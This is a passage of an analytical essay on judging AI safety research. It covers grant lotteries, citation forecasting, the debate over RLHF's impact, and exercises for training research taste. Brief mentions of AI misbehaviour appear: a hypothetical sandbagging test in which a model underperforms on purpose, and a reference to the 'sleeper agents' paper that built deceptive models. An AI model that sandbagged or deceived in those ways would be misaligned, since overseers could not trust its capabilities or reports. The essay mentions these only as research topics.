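Staff discretion is the usual alternative, and a little evidence supports it. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentiles worse than 50, and these did better than expected from their scores. Institute staff had picked them from very many poorly scored applications, presumably for strong reasons. Staff might do less well if they had to choose among hundreds of good applications.

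The Health Research Council of New Zealand was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants when Fang and colleagues wrote. Since then, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has combined a lottery with a jury's choices, the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots between applications at the cutoff that its panels couldn't separate, and the British Academy has drawn lots among small-grant applications that passed a quality check. These schemes show that funders can run lotteries, but not whether lotteries choose better projects than rankings do.

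NIH has instead moved towards discretion. DrugMonkey argues that NIH's choices in 2026 may already have worked much as they would under the August proposal. The proposal could still produce useful data, because NIH would keep calculating exact scores while hiding them from the people who award the money. Researchers could later check whether the hidden scores predicted results among funded applications in the top quarter. The test would be imperfect, since staff would still read the critiques and see reviewers' marks on individual criteria.

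Panels now have less time for each application. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) says that most panels will keep discussing only 30–35% of applications for now, because NIH has more than 35,000 to review for its January 2027 round. Applications in the middle third can still win funding without a discussion. Scores from this period may therefore predict results less well than the ones Li and Agha studied.

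### What carries over to AI safety grants

Like the NIH, AI safety funders must choose among several good plans, but they have fewer judges. An NIH score averages the votes of a whole panel, while the ARM Fund may rely on one manager's investigation and a few extra scores. There is little reason to expect the fund's scores to rank strong applications better than NIH percentiles do. If the correlation among approved grants is also about 0.09, a funder would need to follow roughly 970 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than the 17 that Nuño Sempere could assess in his review.

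Detailed review is also harder to justify for small grants. Boudreau and colleagues' 2012 paper cites an estimate that reviewing one NIH proposal costs $1,700. At that rate, a funder that approves one in five applications spends $8,500 on review for every grant it makes. That is less than 1% of a $1 million grant but 17% of a $50,000 one. For small safety grants, a quick screen followed by a lottery among borderline applications could save a worthwhile share of the budget. A funder would still need to look closely at any project that might do harm.

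The NIH results are harder to apply to AI safety grants, whose applicants tend to be younger. Li and Agha could separate a panel's judgment from an applicant's record because most NIH applicants had long records. Many applicants for safety grants have published little, so reviewers must rely more on the research plan, references and personal acquaintance. The NIH data don't show how well scores predict results for applicants with almost no record.

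The effect of expertise could matter a good deal in a small field. If interpretability specialists score interpretability proposals while generalists score policy proposals, the interpretability applicants may score a point lower because their judges know more about the subject. On the ARM Fund's scale, a point can separate a rejection from a grant. A fund can reduce this problem by having every manager score some proposals outside their own area and checking which managers are consistently harsh.

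Safety funders usually know who the applicants are, though, and that may reverse the effect. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Li, which found that NIH committees, whose members could see applicants' names, were more likely to fund people who had cited the committee's members. Many safety researchers know one another, so a reviewer who works in an applicant's area may be harsher because of their expertise or more lenient because they know the applicant.

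The study's outcome measures apply least well to AI safety. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to health and survival, but had to use papers, citations and patents. Those measures would miss much of what safety grants pay for, such as private tools, policy advice and training. To test its scores, a funder would have to record at the start what each grant is supposed to achieve, and have someone outside the fund check a few years later whether it happened.

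## Early citations as a signal and citations as a measure of importance

Most of the studies of conferences and grants count citations over a few years and use the total to measure how the work turned out. This assumes that papers with many early citations will also have many in the long run, and that citations track importance. The evidence for the first assumption is good, except for the most cited papers, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, especially in AI safety.

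### A formula for a paper's citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled the citation history of a single paper with three ingredients. Papers that already have many citations attract more, because people come across them more often. Every paper's novelty fades. And papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how new and important other researchers find them. The number of citations a paper has collected by time t after publication is then

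c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t - μ)/σ)) - 1)

m is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 over time. The other three values differ between papers. λ is a paper's fitness relative to other papers, μ (immediacy) sets how soon its citations peak, and σ (longevity) sets how slowly they tail off. As t grows, the total approaches m(e^λ - 1), so a paper's lifetime citations depend only on its fitness.

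For one physics paper, Wang and colleagues estimated λ at 2.87, μ at 7.38 and σ at 1.2. With time in days, those values give about 33 citations after two years, 113 after five and 499 over the paper's lifetime. If λ were 10% higher, the two-year count would rise by only about five citations, but the lifetime total would rise to 675. A small error in interpreting early citations can therefore lead to a large error in the forecast.

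To test the model, they fitted it to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers had citation counts within the predicted range. This shows that the ranges were about wide enough, but not how narrow they were. The model also can't predict a second burst of interest, such as the one in old superconductivity papers after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s.

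The forecasts are worst for papers that gain citations slowly, many of which end up among the most cited. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) followed 4,669 physics papers for fifty years and sorted them into four groups by the shape of their citation curves. After two years, the groups had similar citation counts, so early citations couldn't have told them apart. Those counts were only 7% of the eventual total for the slowest group, compared with more than half for the fastest. The slowest group made up 8% of the papers but nearly half of the most cited tenth. Even with ten years of data, the 2013 model's fifty-year forecasts for this group were off by about 40% on average.

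Reia and Fontanari studied only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, about a fifth of those published. This excluded most of the weak papers that early citations are good at identifying, so their conclusion that citation counts are "essentially worthless" for evaluating research goes too far.

### How quickly the forecast improves

*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) compared citations year by year for papers published in 2016, using 3,710 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, and about a million from the biomedical database PubMed.

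| Early count | Citations in 2018 | Citations in 2020 | Citations in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL papers, citations in 2016 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| ACL papers, citations in 2017 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| PubMed papers, citations in 2016 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| PubMed papers, citations in 2017 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

*Correlations between citations in one early year and in one later year, from Church and colleagues.*

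The citation count for the publication year predicts later citations poorly, partly because it covers only part of a year, and adding one more year improves the prediction a lot. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact*, found the same pattern in 293,538 publications with at least one author in Italy. The correlation with total citations after 11 years was 0.39 for citations in the publication year and 0.72 for citations after two years. The later total includes the early citations, which somewhat inflates both figures. In the publication year, the journal's impact factor had about as much weight in their forecast as the citations did, but by the fourth year it had none.

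Studies that compare reviewers' scores with only the first year or two of citations therefore capture much, but not all, of the long-run citation ranking. If reviewers' scores correlate 0.30 with early citations and are related to later citations only through early ones, they would correlate about 0.22 with the 11-year total.

Church and colleagues question whether peer review is worth the effort, since early citations predict later ones far better than the place of publication does. Some of that gap arises because a yes-or-no variable such as "appeared at ACL" can't correlate strongly with citation counts, which vary enormously. Their averages give a fairer comparison. Biomedical papers with at least 20 citations in the year after publication averaged 56 citations in the fourth year, while papers in *Science* averaged 30. But reviewers decide before anyone can cite the paper, and their decision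 affects how many people read it. Early citations could help a funder decide whether to renew a grant, but they come too late for the first award.

### A forecast from the abstract alone

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) tried to predict a paper's citations without using any early ones. Their system converts the title and abstract into 4,096 numbers that represent their meaning, and a small neural network makes a forecast from those numbers and the publication date. They trained the network on the citation records of earlier papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post preprints. For papers from early 2021, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations five years later and 0.47 with PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves heavily cited.

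MIRAI's correlation of 0.62 is about twice the one estimated earlier for ICLR reviewers, but MIRAI had an easier task. It ranked papers from physics, mathematics and computer science together, and Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust for field. A forecaster can do fairly well on such a list just by knowing that machine learning papers get more citations than number theory papers, which doesn't help a reviewer at a single conference. The model that converts the text is also newer than the 2021 papers, so its training data may have included discussions of the ones that became famous.

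MIRAI could still be useful for sorting large numbers of papers. In a second test, on 62,555 papers from early 2024, the 5% it ranked highest received 36.7% of the citations over the next two years. Its rank correlation with those citations was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for the language model GPT-4o, which was not trained specifically for the task. Neither test used research proposals, though, and an abstract usually reports results that a proposal would not yet have.

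Li and Jacobson also used MIRAI to pick the most promising of 32 research ideas written by a language model. Another model rated MIRAI's picks as more significant than unselected ideas, but no more novel or technically sound. A funder who selected for predicted citations might get a similar result.

### Papers that wait decades

Some papers, called "Sleeping Beauties", go almost unnoticed for decades and then become popular. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched for them among 22 million papers. To score each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the publication year to its citations in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtracted the actual count from the line's value and divided the result by that year's citations (or by one, if there were none). They then added up the results. A paper whose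 yearly citations rise by the same amount each year scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then ten in its peak year scores 45.

The papers with the highest scores went largely uncited for much longer. Citations to a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on a method that researchers now use to simplify large data sets, rose sharply starting in 2002. Of the thousand most extreme cases, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites an earlier study of physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, in which more than half of the Sleeping Beauties were application-oriented.

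Ke and colleagues argue that delayed recognition is not exceptional, because the scores form a continuous range with no gap between sleepers and ordinary papers. But 99% of papers score below about 33, which is lower than the score of the made-up paper that went ten years without citations. A safety funder looking at a project with no citations after five years should expect it to stay obscure, unless there is a specific reason to think its audience doesn't exist yet, as there sometimes is for work on the risks of future AI systems.

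### What citations miss and overcount

Suppose an AI company runs the sandbagging test from the earlier example on a new model and delays the release because of the results. If the company publishes nothing about it, the test gets no citations from this use. A regulator can also copy a definition from a safety paper into its guidance without adding to the paper's citation count. Citation counts usually leave out forum posts too.

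Negative results fare even worse. If a team shows convincingly that a popular method doesn't work, other researchers drop it, and nobody writes the papers that would have cited the team. As Church and colleagues put it, "the last word on a topic is not cited." They observe that the most cited papers tend to be those that help others make progress, such as surveys, datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). That help is valuable, but citation counts don't show whether a benchmark measures something important or is merely easy to run.

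Citation counts also favor popular topics. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, so a paper on that subject has many potential citers. A citation also counts the same whether the citing paper builds on the work or refutes it.

Chu and colleagues tested some of these suspicions on 31 benchmarks for hallucination, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). They measured how often other papers cited each benchmark, how many programmers had starred its code on GitHub, and how good the code was. Two researchers also tried to run the code.

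Citations per day correlated most strongly with the h-index of the benchmark's most prominent author, with a rank correlation of 0.71. An author's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. With only 31 benchmarks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. Well-known researchers may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may make better benchmarks, and the data can't separate these explanations.

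Code quality had no significant correlation with citations or stars. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only 27 public repositories, a real correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected. Tidy code also doesn't make a benchmark a good test of safety. Benchmarks with working code had more citations than those with no accessible code. Chu and colleagues infer from this that researchers reward code that runs, but only about three benchmarks had code that didn't run, too few to compare with those whose code did.

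They found that safety benchmarks had more stars than 382 other safety papers on the same topics, but not significantly more citations. However, the comparison papers came from curated reading lists, so they were probably better known than average. Stars and citations were only moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.47).

Even when two papers cite a benchmark and report scores on it, they may have run different versions, because some benchmarks' code has to be changed before it will run. The code for 39% of the benchmarks ran as supplied, and for another 29% it ran only after changes.

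### Links between forum posts

LessWrong posts often link to earlier posts, so one could count these links the way academic databases count citations. This would cover much of the work that those databases leave out and show which posts people still used years later, without asking anyone to vote.

A raw count of links would be a flawed measure of importance because authors link to earlier parts of their own series, roundups link to everything that came out that month, and critics link to posts they think are wrong. The links also come from the same community that votes on karma, so they can't show whether an AI company or a regulator used the work.

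A better measure would count only links that other authors made at least a year later, leaving out roundups. Someone would then read a sample of the linking posts and record whether each built on the earlier post, mentioned it in passing or disputed it. Posts cite papers, and some papers cite posts, so a network combining posts and papers would be better still. Researchers could use it to trace an idea that began on a forum and later became a conference paper, which they couldn't do with either count alone.

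### The case of learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely used technique to come out of AI safety research, though researchers in the field still disagree about whether it has made people safer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In their method, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, much as chess ratings predict who will win. The system then trains to earn high scores. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They hoped the approach would help address the risk of AI systems having objectives that don't match human values.

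NIPS (now NeurIPS) published its three reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One reviewer recommended acceptance and expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community". Another called it a trivial extension of earlier methods, and the third hesitated because it seemed "rather incremental". Those two had a point, since Christiano and colleagues themselves described their key contribution as scaling up an existing approach. But the paper's novelty was a poor guide to its influence. Four years later, in the notes *Human Preferences* (2021), a reader called the paper "a big deal" that is easy to underestimate. The reader had skipped it at first because relying on human feedback seemed like a step backwards. This is a single paper, discussed here only because it became famous, so it can't show how often first impressions are wrong.

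OpenAI finished its first project using RLHF on language models in 2019, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same technique. Thousands of papers have now cited the 2017 paper. A five-year citation count, the kind MIRAI forecasts, would have ended in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends this research on safety grounds. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* explains that Christiano sees RLHF as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder problems, such as how people can supervise an AI system whose work they can't easily judge. Proposed solutions to that problem, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from scarce human judgments. Researchers can also learn more from watching a simple method fail than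 from guessing how it would fail.

Christiano also argues that the commercial effect was small. He says that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it.

A critic in the comments replies that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and, the critic argues, set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimates that ChatGPT affected AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credits RLHF with most of that effect. Other commenters give more credit to the free and convenient chat window. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained mainly on examples of good answers and the other with RLHF, but commenters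 disagree about how much better the RLHF model was and can't be sure that training was the only difference between the two.

Another commenter argues to Christiano that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answers that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but if RLHF was coming anyway, its early arrival brought forward the commercial race as well as the safety benefits.

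The two sides disagree less about the size of the harm than their language suggests. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Neither quantified the benefit to safety research, so even agreeing on the delay wouldn't settle whether RLHF did more good than harm.

Citations can't settle this dispute either. Both sides accept that the 2017 paper was enormously influential, but a safety project can do net harm, which a citation count can't show because it never falls below zero. Anyone recording the outcomes of safety research should therefore record influence and benefit separately. The record of influence would list who used the work and for what. The record of benefit would need judges from both sides of disputes like this one, a scale that allows negative scores, and a statement from each judge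 of what would have happened without the work. For RLHF, the judges would probably agree closely about its influence but hardly at all about its benefit.

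## Research taste and attempts to train it

Two of the three reviewers of the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback thought it added little, while Christiano and colleagues had judged the idea worth pursuing. Researchers often attribute such differences to "research taste". If people can learn taste, a fellowship or funder could train its judges to assess projects better and train the people who propose projects to come up with better ones.

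### Choosing problems and running projects

*Research Taste Exercises* (2021), by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows, uses the term more broadly. His *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) describes taste as the intuitions a researcher gains from experience, including a sense of which ideas are promising and which directions deserve commitment. In this broader sense, taste also guides decisions during a project, such as which odd result to follow up, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, and when to give up.

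Suppose two researchers, A and B, each propose a test for sandbagging. A has the better plan but spends three months on an experiment that could never have settled the question. B has a dull plan but notices in the second week that the model fails only on questions about its own training, and changes the project to study that. A funder who scores the two plans can see that A has better taste in the narrow sense, but not that B may have better taste in the broad sense.

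The broad meaning also makes some parts of taste look easier to learn. Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a person gets feedback. Feedback takes minutes or hours for interpreting the result of one experiment, weeks for deciding whether to abandon a direction, and months for coming up with good research ideas. He advises newcomers to ignore taste at first and practise the skills with faster feedback, which he expects to give them a better base for learning taste. This advice is sensible if decisions with fast and slow feedback draw on the same ability, but they may not.

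### Why experience is a slow teacher

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments, while another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, had spent a career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them, which in practice requires good feedback. A nurse in a ward for newborns can learn the early signs of infection because such signs exist and there are many babies to observe. A stock trader gets plenty of practice but has few reliable cues, because the price already reflects any that are public.

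Research seems to satisfy these conditions for only some decisions. An earlier review that Kahneman and Klein describe found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians, but poor performance among personnel selectors and college admissions officers. They also think it normal for a professional to be skilled at some tasks and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. By the same reasoning, a researcher who is excellent at designing experiments could be an ordinary judge of which problems matter and a poor judge of fellowship applicants.

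Researchers get very little practice at choosing problems. A researcher who finishes three projects a year sees 30 outcomes in a decade. By comparison, chess masters can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn.

How long would it take to find out whether someone has good taste? Suppose 30% of ordinary projects in a field succeed, and a researcher with good taste succeeds 50% of the time. The standard formula for the number of projects needed is

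n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 - p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 - p₁)))² / (p₁ - p₀)²

where p₀ is the ordinary success rate and p₁ is the better one. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₀ = 0.3 and p₁ = 0.5, n is about 43, which is 14 years of work.

| Comparison | Projects needed | Years at three projects a year |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 50% against a known 30% | 43 | 14 |
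| Success rate of 40% against a known 30% | 170 | 57 |
| Success rate of 35% against a known 30% | 680 | 225 |
| One researcher at 50%, another at 30% | 93 each | 31 |

*Approximate figures for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. The last row uses the equivalent formula for two groups.*

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every project clearly succeeds or fails, that success depends on the researcher's choice, and that good choices stay good. Over 14 years of AI research, the models, the methods and the important questions would all change, so the first projects would have little relevance to the last ones. A researcher can learn something from a handful of projects by studying why each one failed, but can't tell from their record alone whether their taste has improved from 30% to 35%, even over a whole career.

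People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, without handwashing in between, and so gave them the disease. A research supervisor's favourite ideas may likewise succeed because they get the most time and money, while nobody tries the ideas the supervisor dismisses. Over time, the supervisor may become confident in their own taste whether or not it is good.

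That feeling of certainty is poor evidence. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt able to predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Nanda sees something similar in new researchers, who often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones.

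### Ways to get an answer sooner

Olah proposes accepting worse feedback in order to get much more of it. In the main exercise, a researcher writes a list of ideas and a mentor rates each from 1 to 10. The two then discuss the ideas they still disagree about after some thought. If each rating takes six minutes, a mentor can rate ten ideas in an hour, while testing them properly could take three years.

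How well a mentor's ratings can replace real outcomes depends on the kind of mistakes the mentor makes. Suppose the ratings have a correlation of 0.33 with how the ideas would turn out, and the errors are random. A learner would then need roughly nine ratings to learn as much as from one real outcome (1/0.33²). Learning as much as from 43 finished projects would take about 390 ratings, or 39 hours of the mentor's time instead of 14 years of research. But if the mentor consistently overrates one kind of idea, the learner will pick up that preference, and more ratings will strengthen it.

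Nanda adds a step in which learners privately rate their own ideas before seeing the mentor's ratings. Before each meeting, they also write down their questions and the answers they expect. During the meeting, they ask about any answer that surprises them. Without a written prediction, a learner can easily hear good advice and believe they would have thought of it anyway.

Researchers can do some exercises without a mentor. Olah recommends that they watch for other people trying ideas they have had themselves, and compare the results with what they expected. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, stopping, and predicting the methods and main results. Both exercises test predictions against real results, but mostly published ones. Suppose 30% of ideas work, and researchers publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. About 63% of published attempts will be successes, so someone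 who learns only from papers will think ideas work about twice as often as they do.

Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they choose problems. Researchers in Klein's field did similar interviews with nurses who could detect infections in newborns before blood tests did. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but when asked about specific cases, they described cues that were not yet in the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then turned these cues into a course for new nurses. A student would therefore probably learn more from asking a mentor what they noticed the week they abandoned a particular project than from asking about their philosophy of research.

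The remaining approach is to shorten the projects. Nanda tells beginners to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and to take at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. They then move on to longer projects, working in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they drop the project by default unless it looks truly promising. At three working days per project, a researcher could finish 43 projects in about six months.

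Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, works in much the same way. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, he describes trying an idea for a few hours or a day, often just by putting questions to a model, and thinking about its importance during or after the experiments. If the result is interesting, he writes about two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sends this to people whose opinions he respects. The most useful comment is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

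Perez treats slow experiments as a warning sign. If a run takes more than a day, a researcher can't start it in the evening and have the answer in the morning. A project that needs a month of preparation before its first result is worse. He also advises keeping a specific alternative in mind, since almost any project seems worth continuing when the only other option is to stop. In one case, contractors were writing test questions for him, and each round took about a week. He spent a weekend getting a language model to write them instead, got hundreds of evaluations, and dropped his other project.

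#### What short projects leave out

A three-day project can show that a method works, but not that anyone needed it. Someone who practises only on short projects may become very good at finding questions with quick answers. Perez names RLHF as an exception to his warning about slow experiments, and guesses that it took a capable team many months of work before it succeeded. A researcher who followed this warning strictly would have passed over RLHF, one of the most influential ideas in the field.

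One reader of the interview objects that Perez's method amounts to doing what is quick and what other people are already talking about, and expects it to produce mostly publications that somebody else would soon have written anyway. Someone suggests in reply that the disagreement is about what holds alignment research back. Fast experiments are the best use of a researcher's time if there are plenty of good ideas and too few people testing them, but a month of thinking may be worth more than twenty experiments if good ideas are scarce.

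Perez partly agrees with the criticism. He says the experimental approach works less well for junior researchers, unless a mentor has already pointed them in a good direction, and works badly for conceptual questions. For example, before building the deceptive models in the "sleeper agents" paper, a colleague spent a week just thinking about what kind of model would be worth building, a question that no quick experiment could have answered.

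### Agreeing with a mentor and being right

A learner who copies a mentor perfectly also copies the mentor's mistakes. For example, a student who had learned to predict Nanda's answers perfectly a few years ago would have learned to recommend work that he now advises against. Nanda and many other researchers wrote papers on small improvements to sparse autoencoders or new uses for them. Sparse autoencoders break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. Nanda now calls that line of work a fad and says the tool didn't transform the field as he had hoped. He has also given up on the more ambitious goal of fully reverse engineering a model.

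Olah warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste. The computer scientist Christian Szegedy goes further in a comment that Olah quotes, saying that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that everyone had called most of his best work useless. Olah thinks there is much truth in this but points out the survivorship bias. Szegedy's rejected ideas succeeded, and people whose ideas were rightly rejected seldom give advice on research taste.

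Still, a learner may do better than the mentor by copying only part of what the mentor does. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's past judgments and applied it to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because a formula, unlike a person, applies the same rule every time.

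A student who learns a mentor's general rules, but not the mentor's moods and lapses, could likewise predict outcomes better than the mentor does. If the mentor is as consistent as the researchers Zhang and colleagues tested (0.59), and the mentor's ratings correlate 0.33 with outcomes, removing the inconsistency would raise the correlation to about 0.43, though the student would still share the mentor's settled prejudices.

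Learning from people who disagree with one another helps protect against those prejudices. Olah recommends finding a neighbouring group of researchers with different taste, stating the strongest version of their view, and listing the ways one's own community has been wrong in recent years. Baig and colleagues found agreement within a community on clear-cut safety proposals, but such agreement is weaker protection, because people who learned from the same mentors may make the same mistakes.

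### A test of taste for fellowship applicants

Nobody appears to have published a trial of Olah's or Nanda's exercises. Olah believes such practice partly explains why his own taste improved, and that the exercises occasionally helped people he mentored, but he says he is hardly an expert. A trial would first need a way to measure taste, and MATS has tried one such measure.

In its summer 2026 admissions round, MATS let research streams ask applicants to take a research-taste test, which involved evaluating a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants took the test, and their scores predicted with an AUC of 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694) whether a mentor's stream would rank them.

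| Result on the test | Applicants | Share that a stream ranked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 46 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 35 |
| Cheated (misused AI tools) | 24 | 12% | 64 |

*Figures from MATS.*

The composite score that MATS calculated from applications did about as well among the same people, with an AUC of 0.624. The two scores were almost unrelated (ρ = 0.03), so if both are informative, combining them should give an AUC of about 0.68, assuming the scores are normally distributed. The cheaters scored as well as the best honest applicants, but streams seldom ranked them. Excluding the cheaters would raise the test's AUC to roughly 0.66.

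But mentors may have ranked people highly because of their test scores. Streams chose whether to use the test, and they could apparently see the results, since MATS says they "looked past the score" of cheaters. If scores did influence the rankings, even a meaningless test would have predicted the rankings to some extent. Streams that asked for the test probably also cared more about the results than other streams would have.

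MATS cautions that the AUC is too high because applicants who took the test had higher composite scores than those who didn't (2.68 against 2.25 on average). But the AUC compares test-takers only with one another, so this difference doesn't raise it. If anything, range restriction would lower it.

More seriously, a ranking is another early judgment, and MATS had no mentor ratings for that cohort yet. Ratings will cover at most the 103 test-takers whom streams ranked, and a correlation across all of them would have a margin of error of about 0.2. Searching for later papers by all 393 test-takers would halve that margin and include the people mentors passed over. It would also show whether high scorers did better research without the fellowship's help.

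### Physicians who trained at the NIH

The best evidence that training can change a research career comes from an NIH program during the Vietnam War. Young American doctors could meet their military obligation by doing research at the NIH in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years. Many applied to avoid the war, so the program attracted people who would otherwise have had little interest in research. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 male physicians who applied between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview stage. Of these, 1,929 attended the program and 1,146 did not.

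The second group makes this study much more informative than a list of successful graduates, because its members had also wanted to attend and had passed the first screen. The attendees had somewhat better academic records, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of attending from his medical school, hospital, publications and other details. They gave more weight to people who were in the group they had been less likely to join. An attendee with a weak record, for example, counted for more than one with a strong record. The researchers made a similar adjustment for physicians who left research.

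Before this weighting, attendees had published an average of 78 papers later in their careers, compared with 37 for the other physicians. After it, the program was estimated to increase the number of papers by 64% and the chance of starting in a research job by 17 percentage points. The program seems to have done more than add years of training, since many of the other physicians learned research elsewhere and attendees spent only about six months longer in training.

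The weighting can't correct for anything the interviewers noticed that isn't in the records. Azoulay and colleagues doubt the interviewers noticed much. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a medical school in Texas that had to admit 50 more students in 1979 after rejecting them at interview, and those students did about as well as the rest. These are good reasons to think selection was partly luck. But seven attendees won Nobel Prizes and none of the other applicants did, so interviewers may have recognised some exceptional people.

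#### Taste, skills, contacts and prestige

Even if the program caused the whole difference, better taste may not be the reason. Attendees also learned laboratory techniques, met leading scientists and added a famous name to their CVs. Azoulay and colleagues say their data can't fully separate these explanations, though they think skills must have played a meaningful part. Physicians who stayed for three years went on to publish 106% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed for two published 49% more. A third year would add little prestige, but it would add contacts as well as skills, and supervisors presumably encouraged the most promising trainees to stay.

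The result closest to taste is that graduates of the program, which emphasised moving between patients and the laboratory, kept working in that style for decades. Their output of basic science rose most, followed by work linking laboratory findings to disease. So training can have a lasting influence on which problems people choose.

It is harder to tell whether they chose better problems. If they had, a clearly larger share of their papers would probably have been highly cited. The program increased the number of highly cited papers only slightly more than it increased the number of papers overall, and this difference didn't hold for the most cited 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from doing more research, not from a higher success rate per paper.

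AI safety fellowships differ from the NIH program in ways that matter for taste. The NIH program lasted at least eight times as long as the 12-week MATS fellowship, and one senior NIH scientist stressed that trainees should choose their own problems. Many MATS fellows work on topics that their mentors have shaped or assigned. That may be the best way to produce a good paper in three months, but it gives fellows little practice at choosing problems.

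### Practice at scored predictions

Forecasting resembles research taste but is much easier to score. In an early study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term predictions from political and economic experts over about fifteen years. The experts forecast political events no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many accidents.

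Results are better for questions with nearer deadlines. Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, mostly on political questions that had clear answers within a year or so. The organisers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, a lesson of less than an hour on habits such as starting from how often similar events happen. Over four years, their Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of volunteers who didn't get the lesson. Both groups got scores during the tournament, so the improvement came from the lesson and not from the scoring.

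A safety researcher could practise the same habits on experiments by writing down the probability of each possible result before running them. If results they call 70% likely happen only half the time, detecting this would take about 43 such predictions, by the same formula as before. A researcher who makes three of these predictions a week will have enough in 14 weeks, whereas predicting the outcomes of three projects a year would take 14 years.

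Practice at predicting experimental results trains only part of research taste. A researcher could become very good at it and still run experiments that nobody needs. Projects that change the field would also remain hard to foresee, because they are rare. According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail, which is less common.

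### A trial of the exercises

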